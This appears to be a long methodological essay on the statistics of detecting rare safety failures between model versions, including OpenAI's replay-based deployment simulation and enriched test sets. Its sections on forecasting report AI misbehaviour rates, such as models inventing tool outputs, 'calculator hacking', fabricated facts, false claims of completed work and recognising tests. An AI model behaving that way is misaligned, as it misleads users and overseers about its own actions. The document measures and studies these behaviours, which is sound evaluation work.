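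| 3 | 8 and 24 | 7,800–8,700 | 78,000–87,000 | 780,000–870,000 |
| 5 | 3 and 15 | 2,900–3,600 | 29,000–36,000 | 290,000–360,000 |

Each row requires a fixed number of failures, so the number of responses needed is inversely proportional to the old rate. Detecting a doubling of GPT-5.4's calculator hacking rate from 35.2 per 100,000 responses would take about 67,000 to 70,000 responses per version. These sample sizes assume the developer tests once, after collecting all the planned responses, because repeated checks during collection raise the false-alarm rate.

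Advice for ordinary benchmarks doesn't apply to rates this low. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000 questions, after a worked example in which 969 questions are enough to detect a difference of three percentage points. The difference in the running example is 0.4 points, and with 1,000 responses per version, the conditional test would detect it only 20% of the time.

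### Using an old rate that is already well measured

Much of the uncertainty comes from the old version's failure count. If that version's true rate were known to be exactly one in 1,000, the developer would only have to test the new version. They would need about 1,350 responses for 80% power, and would count five or more failures as evidence of an increase. Testing both versions takes about 6,200 responses in total.

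In practice the old rate is an estimate, and the conditional test can allow for this. If the failure rate has not changed, each failure comes from the new version with probability *n*₁/(*n*₀ + *n*₁), where *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the numbers of old and new responses, which can differ. Suppose the old version failed 30 times in 30,000 responses and the new one failed five times in 1,345. With no change in the rate, each failure would have a 4.3% chance of coming from the new version, and the two-sided p-value is 0.032. Treating the old rate as exact would give 0.024.

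A developer can reuse the 30,000 old responses for later candidates, which avoids collecting more responses with each update tested. But the comparisons then share any error in the old estimate. Thirty failures in 30,000 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.7 to 1.4 per 1,000. If the old sample happened to contain too many failures, every candidate will look better than it should. The old and new responses also have to use the same mix of prompts and the same settings, and be scored by the same judge.

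### Responses that aren't independent

The coin-toss argument fails when failures come in groups. If all 15 of the new version's failures are repeated answers to one bad prompt, they are closer to one toss than to 15. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. For groups of *k* responses each, it is:

1 + (*k* − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between groups. It is 1 if responses to the same prompt always agree, and 0 if they are no more alike than responses to different prompts. The effective sample size is the number of responses divided by the design effect.

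In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) told Qwen 2.5 7B to refuse harmful requests and gave it StrongREJECT's 313 prompts 25 times each. Their judge labelled 46 of the 7,825 responses as failures, or 5.9 per 1,000, and all 46 came from six prompts. If those six failed equally often, ρ is about 0.274 and the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.274 = 7.6. The 7,825 responses then estimate the rate about as precisely as 1,030 independent ones would, and the standard error rises from 0.9 to 2.4 per 1,000. If the failures were split among the six prompts as unevenly as possible, the design effect would be about 20 and the effective sample size about 390. The experiment used a temperature of 0.2, which tends to make repeated answers more alike than they would be at 1.0.

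Sampling each prompt more often improves precision only up to a limit, because the effective sample size approaches the number of prompts divided by ρ (about 1,140 here) as *k* grows. Broadwater and Broadwater also tested 5,694 prompts from another safety benchmark, AIRBench, first with five responses each and then in a separate run with 150. The failure rate was 7.50% and then 7.54% for Qwen, and 0.63% both times for Gemma 3n E4B. The longer run found many more prompts that could fail (1,554 instead of 771 for Qwen), which helps locate problems. New prompts usually improve an estimate of the overall rate more than further responses to old ones.

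Near-duplicate prompts have the same effect as repeated answers. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured ρ at about 0.74 for maths problems that differed only in details such as names and numbers, and at 0.034 for programming tasks from the same code repository. With ten variants of each prompt and ρ at 0.74, the design effect is 7.7, so a comparison that needed 3,100 independent responses per version would need about 24,000. With ten loosely related prompts per group and ρ at 0.034, the same comparison would need about 4,050.

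Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the correlations observed within each group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, as if the sample were about one-ninth the size. The method needs a fair number of groups. In Qiu's maths tests, with 100 problems built from ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, which serves the same purpose as clustered standard errors, raised this coverage to 85%. Widening the intervals by a design effect estimated from other problems raised coverage to between 93% and 98%.

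Rare failures make ρ harder to estimate. If only six prompts out of thousands fail, those six supply nearly all the information about clustering. Qiu's correction worked for average scores on tasks where success and failure were both common. A developer measuring rare violations would need a large earlier test to estimate ρ even moderately well. It is safer to use as many unrelated prompts as possible, with one response to each.

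### Giving both versions the same prompts

A developer can reduce some of the noise by giving both versions the same prompts. McNemar's test then counts only the prompts on which exactly one version fails. If nothing has changed, that version is equally likely to be the old one or the new one, so the calculation is again the same as for a series of coin tosses. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses an exact one-sided form of the test to check whether an optimised model is less accurate than the original.

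Suppose the old version fails on three of 3,000 prompts and the new one fails on 15 of the same 3,000. A paired test counts only the prompts where exactly one version fails. If the new version also fails on the old version's three, the comparison is 0 against 12, and pairing lowers the two-sided p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0005. If the two sets of failures don't overlap, the comparison is 3 against 15, and the p-value stays at 0.0075.

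Pairing therefore helps when particular prompts reliably cause failures in both versions. If every prompt carries the same small risk, the chance that both versions fail on a given prompt is 0.001 × 0.005, or five in a million, so overlap is very unlikely. Pairing helps most when every prompt that fails in the old version also fails in the new one. The variance of the difference then falls from (*p*₀ + *p*₁)/*n* to about (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*n*, a reduction of 2/(*R* + 1), which is a third for a fivefold rise and two-thirds for a doubling. By exact calculation, detecting a fivefold rise would take just under 2,000 prompts in this best case, compared with about 3,100 without pairing.

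Miller calls the reduction in variance "free" because pairing requires no extra responses. Bowyer and colleagues note that pairing can increase the variance if the two versions' results are negatively correlated, but this is unlikely for two versions of one model. Pairing also prevents a chance difference in the prompts from looking like a change in the model. A developer who samples each prompt several times should calculate the share of each version's responses that fail on each prompt and compare those shares, so that repeated answers don't count as separate evidence. The developer should do the same for each group of near-duplicate prompts.

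### Showing that the rate hasn't risen

A non-significant result may only mean that the test was too small, like the 500-response comparison in the running example. To support a claim of no important increase, the developer needs a non-inferiority test. In this test, the developer chooses a margin and tries to reject the null hypothesis that the increase is at least that large.

Suppose the margin is a doubling. If the new rate were twice the old one, each failure would have a two-thirds chance of coming from the new version. With ten failures from each version, the probability that ten or fewer of the 20 would come from the new one is 9.2%, so the test wouldn't rule out a doubling at the 5% level. With 15 from each, the corresponding probability is 4.3%, which is just low enough to rule it out. Equivalently, the developer can check whether the one-sided 95% upper limit for the ratio of the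 new rate to the old is below 2.

Showing that a rate hasn't doubled takes more data than detecting a doubling. Gu and colleagues give exact sample sizes for the conditional test at a one-sided 5% level and 90% power. If the rates are truly equal, ruling out a doubling takes enough responses to expect 40 failures from each version, or 40,000 responses per version if one response in 1,000 fails. Detecting an actual doubling takes enough responses to expect 27 failures from the old version, or 27,000 responses per version if the old version fails at that same rate.

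Poor measurement can make this test too easy to pass. A judge that wrongly flags harmless responses at the same rate for both versions pulls the measured ratio towards 1, as does any other flaw that makes the versions look alike. Such flaws hide a change in an ordinary comparison, but here they produce evidence that the rate didn't change.

The margin can also be an absolute difference, which is useful when failures are so rare that neither test finds any, because such results can never satisfy a ratio margin. If the new version produces no failures in 3,000 responses, the zero-event bound limits its failure rate, and therefore any increase, to 0.1% at 95% confidence. A developer could then claim that the update causes at most one additional failure per 1,000 responses. That claim would still allow a rise from one in 100,000 to 90 in 100,000, so the margin has to reflect how much harm such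 an increase would cause at the expected traffic.

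## The case for counting failures on representative traffic

A sample-size calculation works for any set of prompts, but if the prompts are unlike the ones users send, a developer can measure the difference between two versions precisely and still not know how often users will encounter a failure. One solution is to sample test prompts from real use, in proportion to how often they occur, and count failures directly.

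OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) argues for counting failures on a representative sample of traffic, where the share of responses that fail is already an estimate of the deployment rate. Most safety tests instead use prompts that someone wrote or picked because they expected trouble. These prompts cover only the kinds of trouble that person thought of, in proportions unrelated to real use. Models also tend to recognise them as tests, which they rarely did with replayed conversations. Williams and colleagues argue that the two remaining problems with a representative sample are collecting enough responses and having an audit sensitive enough to find the violations among them.

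OpenAI treats the first problem as a matter of computing power. Simulating more traffic widens coverage, whereas a traditional test suite grows only when people write more tests. The company still wants to use difficult prompts to test for failures that are both very rare and very harmful. Some outsiders also prefer ordinary traffic. In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator thezvi cares more about whether a model rarely makes hateful statements in practice than about whether someone can trick it into making them.

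### Replaying old conversations

Before release, a new version has no real traffic to sample. Deployment simulation borrows the traffic of the version already in use. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. The developer samples user messages at random from recent conversations with the old version. For each one, they keep the conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and discard everything after it.
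2. The new version writes the next response to each prefix, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of violation that nobody has yet listed.
4. A judge with fixed instructions labels every response for each listed violation. The share of failures becomes the forecast of the deployment rate, and the developer freezes it.
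5. After release, the developer applies the same judge to the new version's real traffic and compares the result with the forecast.

The fifth step makes it possible to check the forecast against later traffic. A score on a set of difficult prompts cannot be checked this way because it is not an estimate of the rate of violations in deployment.

The method simulates only one response per conversation, so the earlier replies in each prefix come from the old version, even where the new version would have answered differently and changed the course of the conversation. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

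### Separating a change in the model from a change in its users

Suppose a violation occurs in 10 of every 100,000 responses before an update and in 20 afterwards. The new version may be worse, or users may have started sending riskier messages, perhaps because of a news event or a new feature. Counts from real use can't separate these explanations, because the traffic may have changed along with the model.

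Replaying the same prefixes through both versions holds the traffic fixed. If the old version fails on 10 per 100,000 of the old prefixes and the new version on 12, the update raised the rate by a factor of 1.2. The remaining factor, 20/12 or about 1.67, comes from the change in traffic. In general:

(new model, new traffic) / (old model, old traffic) = [(new model, old traffic) / (old model, old traffic)] × [(new model, new traffic) / (new model, old traffic)]

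The first factor on the right is available before release. It shows whether the model's conduct has changed, but only for the kinds of conversation people had with the old version. If the update makes the model worse mainly at something users have just begun to do, the first factor will be close to 1 and the damage will appear in the second.

The developer should replay the old version too, even though it already has that version's real responses. Any flaw in the replay then cancels out if it affects both versions equally. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares two simulations for this reason.

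Using the same prefixes also allows a paired test. OpenAI found that accounting for pairing made little difference when it compared GPT-5.5's real responses with replays of the same conversations. This suggests that a failure often doesn't recur when the model answers the same message again.

### OpenAI's forecasting record

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before answering. The rates describe a large part of ChatGPT's traffic, but they exclude business accounts, programming tools, conversations with attached files, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models.

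The forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered the rates of 20 kinds of violation. Eleven concern the content of responses, such as harassment or sexual material. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing search results. Similar forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were made retrospectively.

Across the 60 forecasts, the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times that.

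The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some violations are hundreds of times more common than others in every version, so any forecast that ranks them roughly correctly will score well. In the published rates for GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the correlation between forecast and outcome is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates. The median errors are also close, at 1.47 for the simulation and 1.53 for the old rates.

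A few categories show how differently the two forecasts can behave:

| Violation (rates per 100,000 responses) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

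The method was most accurate for the violation in the first row. GPT-5.4 misreported or invented the output of its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The forecast implied that the rate would fall to less than a sixth of its old level, but the rate more than tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

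#### The preregistered test

Before looking at the outcomes, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat a forecast of no change, which reuses the previous version's rate. They scored each forecast *p* by its negative log-likelihood per response:

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)]/*N*

Here *N* is the number of real responses sampled after release, and *K* is how many of them were failures. The score is lower when the forecast gave the observed count a higher probability. The comparison is the simulation's score minus the no-change forecast's score, averaged across categories.

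The simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two forecasts were equally good, each category's difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. To test the average, the researchers therefore reversed the signs of the 20 differences in every possible combination. About 66% of the combinations favoured the simulation at least as strongly as the real data did (p = 0.66).

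This scoring rule penalises an error of a given factor about 70 times as heavily for fabricated facts as for extremism, because the actual rate of fabricated facts is 70 times higher. Three categories (fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking) account for about 81% of the sum of the absolute differences. Leaving out fabricated facts alone would have made the average favour the simulation. The test does not support the claim that simulation beats last version's rate, but because the result depends so heavily on three categories, it is also weak evidence that the two are equally good.

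This test used forecasts that Williams and colleagues revised after GPT-5.4's release. They had registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered the revised set on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The outcomes therefore can't have influenced the revision, but the revised forecasts came too late to inform a decision about release. The first set failed to beat the old rates, with a p-value of 0.64.

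The revised set initially gave a lower p-value, 0.20. Williams and colleagues then found that they had copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. Correcting the error raised the p-value to 0.66. None of the three versions supported the hypothesis.

#### Changes, which matter more than levels

A developer deciding on a release mainly wants to know what will get worse, which a forecast of no change can't show. The simulation came closer to the new rate than the old rate did in eight of the 11 categories whose real rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in three of the nine that changed less. Part of this difference comes from how the categories were grouped, because a forecast of no change is necessarily off by at least a factor of 1.5 for every category in the first group.

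The direction of change is a fairer test. Across all releases and categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes of at least 1.5-fold. For content violations, it was right on 12 of 13 changes, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's tests on difficult prompts. The simulation's one error was on sexual content in GPT-5.2, which it predicted would fall by about a third but which rose by two-thirds.

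Before release, though, a developer knows only the predicted changes. The published tables can be used to check how well these matched the real changes for nine content categories over three updates. In six of these 27 comparisons, the simulation predicted a rise of at least 1.5-fold. The real rate rose in all six, and by at least that factor in five. This is a good record for warnings, but six is a small sample. For three other large rises, the simulation predicted smaller increases in two cases and a fall in the third.

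The simulation also tended to understate the large increases. Extremist content rose 5.6-fold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, close to the running example's ratio, but the simulated rate rose only from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000. The direction was right, but if each simulation used about 200,000 responses, the count rose from one failure to two, which is no evidence of a change.

### How rare a violation the method can find

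Williams and colleagues also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in GPT-5.4's real traffic more than 2.86 times per 100,000 responses. They assumed that their audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times among the roughly 700,000 sampled conversations. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, so the chance of missing each one could be at most 0.5%.

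The threshold follows from the Poisson distribution. A violation expected to appear ten times has a 46% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, so the audit would often miss it. That chance falls to 0.5% when the expected count reaches 20, which is a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 in a sample of 700,000. For a violation already on the list, the judge counts every case and the ten-occurrence rule doesn't apply. Finding no cases in a sample of 700,000 would put the violation's rate below 0.43 per 100,000 at 95% confidence.

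The audit of GPT-5.4's traffic found nothing new, but a violation just below the threshold could still exist. At ChatGPT's June 2025 message volume, such a violation would occur about 75,000 times a day. The result also depends on the assumption that the audit never misses a violation that appears ten times. The only evidence for this assumption is that the audit would have found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1 before its release. Calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour in that model, so this shows little about how well the audit finds rarer ones.

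The threshold applies to the audit of real traffic after release. Simulations before release used smaller samples, and OpenAI says these simulations can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 contains one failure on average and none 37% of the time. Applying the same ten-occurrence rule to 200,000 simulated responses would raise the threshold for new violations to ten per 100,000.

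Samples of this size are already useful for known violations. With 200,000 independent responses from each version, a developer has about 80% power to detect a doubling if the old rate is at least 12 per 100,000. Thirteen of the 20 categories met that condition in GPT-5.2. The same power to detect a fivefold rise requires an old rate of at least 1.5 per 100,000, and every category except extremism met that condition. These figures assume a faithful replay and a judge that makes few mistakes, but they support the claim that much of the problem is sample size.

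Much rarer failures are still impractical to count. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have a 9.5% chance of containing it, and a 95% chance would require 30 million. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, which would produce more failures, but the estimate would no longer be a simple count.

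### What makes the forecasts wrong

A forecast can miss because the replay differs from the live product or because the new version's users behave differently. Williams and colleagues separated these errors after GPT-5.4's release by replaying the model on its own traffic. Any gap between that replay and GPT-5.4's real rate must come from the replay. If GPT-5.4's simulated rates differ between its own traffic and GPT-5.2's, the difference must come from the conversations, apart from sampling noise. The two errors multiply, and they can partly cancel if they point in opposite directions.

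The replay caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error on calculator hacking. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the replay was inaccurate mainly because they generated the simulated responses with different software from the live product's. They say they have since fixed this.

This is encouraging for the method, since software is easier to correct than a forecast of what users will do. But comparing two simulations doesn't remove every such error. If the replay suppresses a behaviour that depends on a working browser tool, both versions may appear to behave well, and the ratio of their failure rates won't show the change.

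Tools are the harder part of the problem. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to outside systems, whose contents have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model imitate the tools' responses. They gave this second model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services.

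They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. Another model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time when the simulation had all the aids and 11.6% of the time when it had none; guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.4's simulated violation rates roughly matched its actual ones here as well, which realistic-looking continuations alone would not guarantee.

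#### Traffic that won't hold still

Violation rates also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates within each earlier deployment and found that the rate for a typical category varied more during a deployment than between consecutive releases. But for the most variable quarter of categories, the difference between releases was larger.

They don't attribute all of this to users. OpenAI changed its system prompts (standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message) and other settings while the models were in use, and the data can't separate the effects of those changes from the effects of shifts in traffic. Some of the variation is probably chance. If the weekly rates came from the same samples, GPT-5.1's 200,000 conversations over four weeks would average about 50,000 a week. A violation with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would then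 produce five failures in an average week, with a typical error of 45%.

Ordinary drift may swamp the effect of an update, so comparing production rates before and after a release is a poor way to judge the update, and replaying a common set of prefixes is worth the effort. Forecasting a release is still worthwhile, but a rate that was accurate for the first fortnight may be wrong two months later, even if the model is the same. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods and now think that using only the most recent conversations might have worked better.

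The choice of conversations can considerably affect the estimated failure rate. In the published tables, GPT-5.2's simulated rate of sexual content is 37.8 per 100,000 in the comparison with GPT-5.1 and 100.3 in the comparison with GPT-5.4, while its real rate was 88.7. The simulated rates most likely differ because the first simulation replayed GPT-5.1's traffic and the second replayed GPT-5.2's own, though changes to the replay software may have contributed.

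Collecting more old traffic doesn't help with new uses, because old traffic doesn't contain them. If a new version can control a computer for hours, conversations with a version that couldn't will include few requests for it to do so. Users may also learn what a model will tolerate and adapt their requests over weeks. Williams and colleagues warn that their results, which come from successive models in one series, are not evidence that the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. The method is most trustworthy for an update that leaves the product much as it was, which is also when a developer is most likely to assume that nothing has changed.

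### A version for outsiders

Only the company that runs a model has its users' conversations. To find out what outsiders could do, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Its creators gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by giving people free access to older OpenAI models if they agreed to share their chats. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final response to 100,000 of these conversations.

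Forecasts from WildChat missed the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. They correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to separate common violations from rare ones but too imprecise to detect many changes between versions, because most differences between successive releases are smaller than 2.44-fold.

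*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and reported a correlation of 0.65, with about 95% of forecasts within a factor of 11 of the real rate. It also reported that WildChat reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, although the behaviour didn't exist when people wrote the original messages.

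The forecasts were least accurate where use has changed most since 2024. In six categories closely tied to tools and long tasks, such as false claims about completed work, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's judge uses to identify deception. Williams and colleagues found that without this reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, although the difference was not statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies, so an outsider can compare rival models on the same conversations. In these studies, however, only OpenAI's forecasts have so far been tested against real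 traffic.

### Forecasts in system cards

OpenAI has published forecast rates since the study appeared, though not for every release. In its GPT-5.6 card, from July 2026, OpenAI estimates that 8.6 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, would break its harassment policy. That figure can't be compared with GPT-5.4's 63.4, because OpenAI changed the simulation considerably in between.

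OpenAI compared simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. It expected sexual content violations to rise from about 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and poor responses on mental health to fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It also expected less concealed uncertainty and fewer false claims of completed work. OpenAI counted a change as significant if Fisher's test gave a p-value below 0.1, and it did not correct for testing many categories. If nothing had changed, twenty tests at that level would produce up to two false alarms on average, so one or two of these four findings could easily be noise.

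The card also reports how closely the simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's known rates. For disallowed content, the median error was 1.2-fold, and most errors were consistent with chance. For misaligned behaviour, the median was 1.5-fold, and several errors were too large for chance to explain. This check is valuable because a developer can do it before release. The card does not score the earlier forecasts of GPT-5.5, because OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison infeasible. It promised to make such a comparison possible in future. Developers can be held accountable for a forecast only if it can still be checked, so a developer who improves the method should also keep the old version running until the results are in.

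In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for updated versions of two of the models, reported results on difficult prompts but no simulated rates. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reported a simulation of employees' coding work with more than 54,000 tasks. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for seriously misaligned behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that employees' work differs from outside use, so the simulation doesn't directly measure safety for the public. For disallowed content, the card again relies on difficult prompts, and OpenAI says the error rates on these don't represent ordinary traffic.

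## The case for enriched test sets and weighting back to real use

Difficult prompts do, however, produce far more failures per response than ordinary traffic, so a developer needs far fewer of them to compare two versions. Suppose a developer builds an enriched test set, made of prompts likely to cause trouble, and it raises both versions' failure rates twentyfold, from one and five in 1,000 to 2% and 10%. At these rates the variance formula needs its full form, *p*(1 − *p*), and the number of responses per version for 80% power is:

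*n* = 7.85 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.90)/(0.10 − 0.02)² ≈ 134

About 140 responses from each version therefore replace the roughly 2,900 that a representative sample would need. The expected counts are still about 3 and 14 failures, so the developer gets the same evidence from a twentieth of the responses. For rarer violations, the reduction can be much larger. If the old rate is one in 100,000 and some set of prompts raises it to 2%, the same 140 responses replace about 290,000. A small test is also easier to judge well, because experts can read 280 responses carefully, but few developers would pay them to read 5,900.

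All this assumes that testers can tell in advance which prompts are likely to fail. Broadwater and Broadwater tested that assumption on the AIRBench prompts that had produced no failures in five responses. They trained a classifier on the wording and meaning of other prompts, used it to rank the apparently safe ones by predicted risk, and checked the ranking against a run with 150 responses per prompt. The top tenth contained 25.4% of the prompts that failed for Qwen 2.5 7B and 18.7% for Gemma 3n E4B, compared with 10% for a random tenth. For Qwen, ranking prompts by their similarity to known failures worked almost as well. The concentration is modest, partly because the experiment excluded prompts that had already failed in the first five responses, which were the most obvious cases.

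### What survives selection

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with rare diseases. Following 100,000 people until a few fall ill is slow, so a case-control study starts with people who have the disease (the cases), adds a sample of people who don't (the controls), and compares how common the suspected exposure was in each group.

For a model update, the failures are the cases and the new version is the exposure. Suppose each version gives 100,000 responses, with 100 failures from the old version and 500 from the new. An analyst keeps all 600 failures and a random 600 of the 199,400 other responses, about 299 from the new version and 301 from the old. In this smaller set, the new version fails 63% of the time and the old one 25%. These percentages don't estimate the real failure rates, and their ratio is 2.5 instead of 5. But the odds ratio is (500/100)/(299/301), or about 5.0, the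 same as in the full data, where it nearly equals the rate ratio. If the analyst kept only a random subset of the failures, or more of the other responses, the odds ratio would stay about the same because both versions' counts would change by the same factor.

Enriched test sets lack this protection, because the developer selects prompts instead of outcomes. Let *s*(*x*) be the chance that the test draws prompt *x*, let *p*₀(*x*) be the old version's failure probability on it, and let *R*(*x*) be the factor by which the update multiplies that probability. The ratio that the test measures is:

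Σ *s*(*x*) *p*₀(*x*) *R*(*x*) / Σ *s*(*x*) *p*₀(*x*)

This is an average of the prompts' individual ratios, weighted by how many of the old version's failures each prompt contributes to the test. If the update multiplies every prompt's risk by the same factor, the enriched set gives the right ratio however the developer chose the prompts. If the update affects some kinds of prompt more than others, the result depends on the choice. The absolute rate and the absolute difference don't survive selection in either case. (There is also a ceiling. On prompts where the old version already fails 30% of the time, the new version can't fail five times as often.)

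A case-control study is biased if the way people enter it depends on their exposure. Developers often build enriched sets from prompts that made the previous version fail, which creates an equivalent bias. Suppose both versions fail on 8% of attempts at such prompts. The old version's recorded failure rate on the set is 100%, because only prompts it failed on were included, so an identical new version would appear to remove 92% of the failures. Running the old version again corrects this. But the set still omits prompts on which only the new version fails, so it remains better at detecting improvements than regressions.

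### Weighting groups back to real use

A developer who knows how often each kind of prompt occurs can recover the deployment rate. They divide traffic into groups (statisticians call them strata), test each group separately, and add up the results in proportion to the groups' real sizes. If group *h* makes up a share *W*ₕ of traffic and produces *k*ₕ failures in *n*ₕ responses, the estimate and its variance are:

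- estimated rate = Σ *W*ₕ × *k*ₕ/*n*ₕ
- variance = Σ *W*ₕ² × *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)/*n*ₕ

Suppose a classifier marks 1% of traffic as risky, and the old version of a model fails on 8% of those prompts and 0.02% of the rest. Its failure rate in deployment is 0.01 × 8% + 0.99 × 0.02% = 0.0998%, or about one in 1,000, and four-fifths of its failures come from the risky prompts. The developer tests 500 prompts from each group. An update would raise the failure rate in deployment to five in 1,000 if it raised the rate on risky prompts to 48%, or the rate on ordinary prompts to 0.42%, while the other rate stayed the same.

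| Version | Expected failures, 500 risky prompts | Expected failures, 500 ordinary prompts | Deployment rate per 1,000 | Standard error per 1,000 | Random responses needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 40 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 2,450 |
| New, worse on risky prompts | 240 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 0.66 | 11,300 |
| New, worse on ordinary prompts | 40 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 2.87 | 600 |

A rise from 40 failures to 240 is unmistakable, and a few dozen risky prompts would have revealed it. For detecting that kind of change, the 1,000 responses are more informative than 11,000 drawn at random. If responses to the ordinary prompts get worse instead, the same test is less informative than a random sample of the same size. Anyone who then pooled the two groups without weighting would see failures rise from about 40 to 42 and conclude that nothing had changed.

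The weights explain the difference. One failure among the risky prompts adds 0.01/500 to the estimate, or 0.02 per 1,000. One failure among the ordinary prompts adds 0.99/500, or 1.98 per 1,000, which is twice the old version's deployment rate. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the ordinary prompts happen to produce zero, one or two failures.

If ordinary prompts fail 0.42% of the time, there is a 12% chance that all 500 responses to them will be clean. If that happens and the risky group produces its expected 40 failures, the estimated deployment rate is 0.8 per 1,000, while the true rate is 5 per 1,000. Putting the observed rates into the variance formula gives a 95% interval of 0.56 to 1.04 per 1,000, which misses the true rate because the formula assigns no uncertainty to a group with no failures. The developer has to use the zero-event bound for that group. The bound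 allows an ordinary failure rate of up to 0.6%, which alone would contribute 5.9 failures per 1,000 over all traffic. Allowing for uncertainty in both groups, the upper limit on the deployment rate is a little over 8 per 1,000.

With the conditional test, detecting the rise on ordinary prompts with 80% power would take about 2,200 ordinary responses from each version. A representative sample needs about 3,100 to detect any fivefold rise, so enrichment saves little if the failures occur on prompts where nobody expected them.

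### Weighting individual prompts

Two groups make poor use of a classifier that gives every prompt its own risk score. The same logic works prompt by prompt. Let *d*(*x*) be the share of real traffic that consists of prompt *x*, and *s*(*x*) the chance of drawing it for the test, as before. The importance weight is *w*(*x*) = *d*(*x*)/*s*(*x*), so a prompt that the test draws ten times as often as users send it has a weight of 0.1. The developer adds up the weights of the responses that failed and divides by the number of responses:

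estimated rate = (1/*n*) Σ *w*(*x*ᵢ) *y*ᵢ

Here *y*ᵢ is 1 if response *i* is a failure and 0 otherwise. A single draw has an expected value of Σ *s*(*x*) × [*d*(*x*)/*s*(*x*)] × *p*(*x*). The *s*(*x*) cancels and leaves Σ *d*(*x*) *p*(*x*), which is the deployment rate. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any choice of *s*, provided that *s*(*x*) is above zero for every real prompt that can fail. (The same weights can be applied to a model's responses instead of its prompts, which is one form of amplification.)

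If the developer selects from a log of *N* prompts and includes prompt *i* with probability π*ᵢ*, the corresponding formula is (1/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ/π*ᵢ*, summed over the sampled prompts. A prompt with a one in 100 chance of selection stands for 100 prompts in the log. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) traces this formula, usually called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. The formula for groups is a special case in which every prompt in a group has the same chance of selection.

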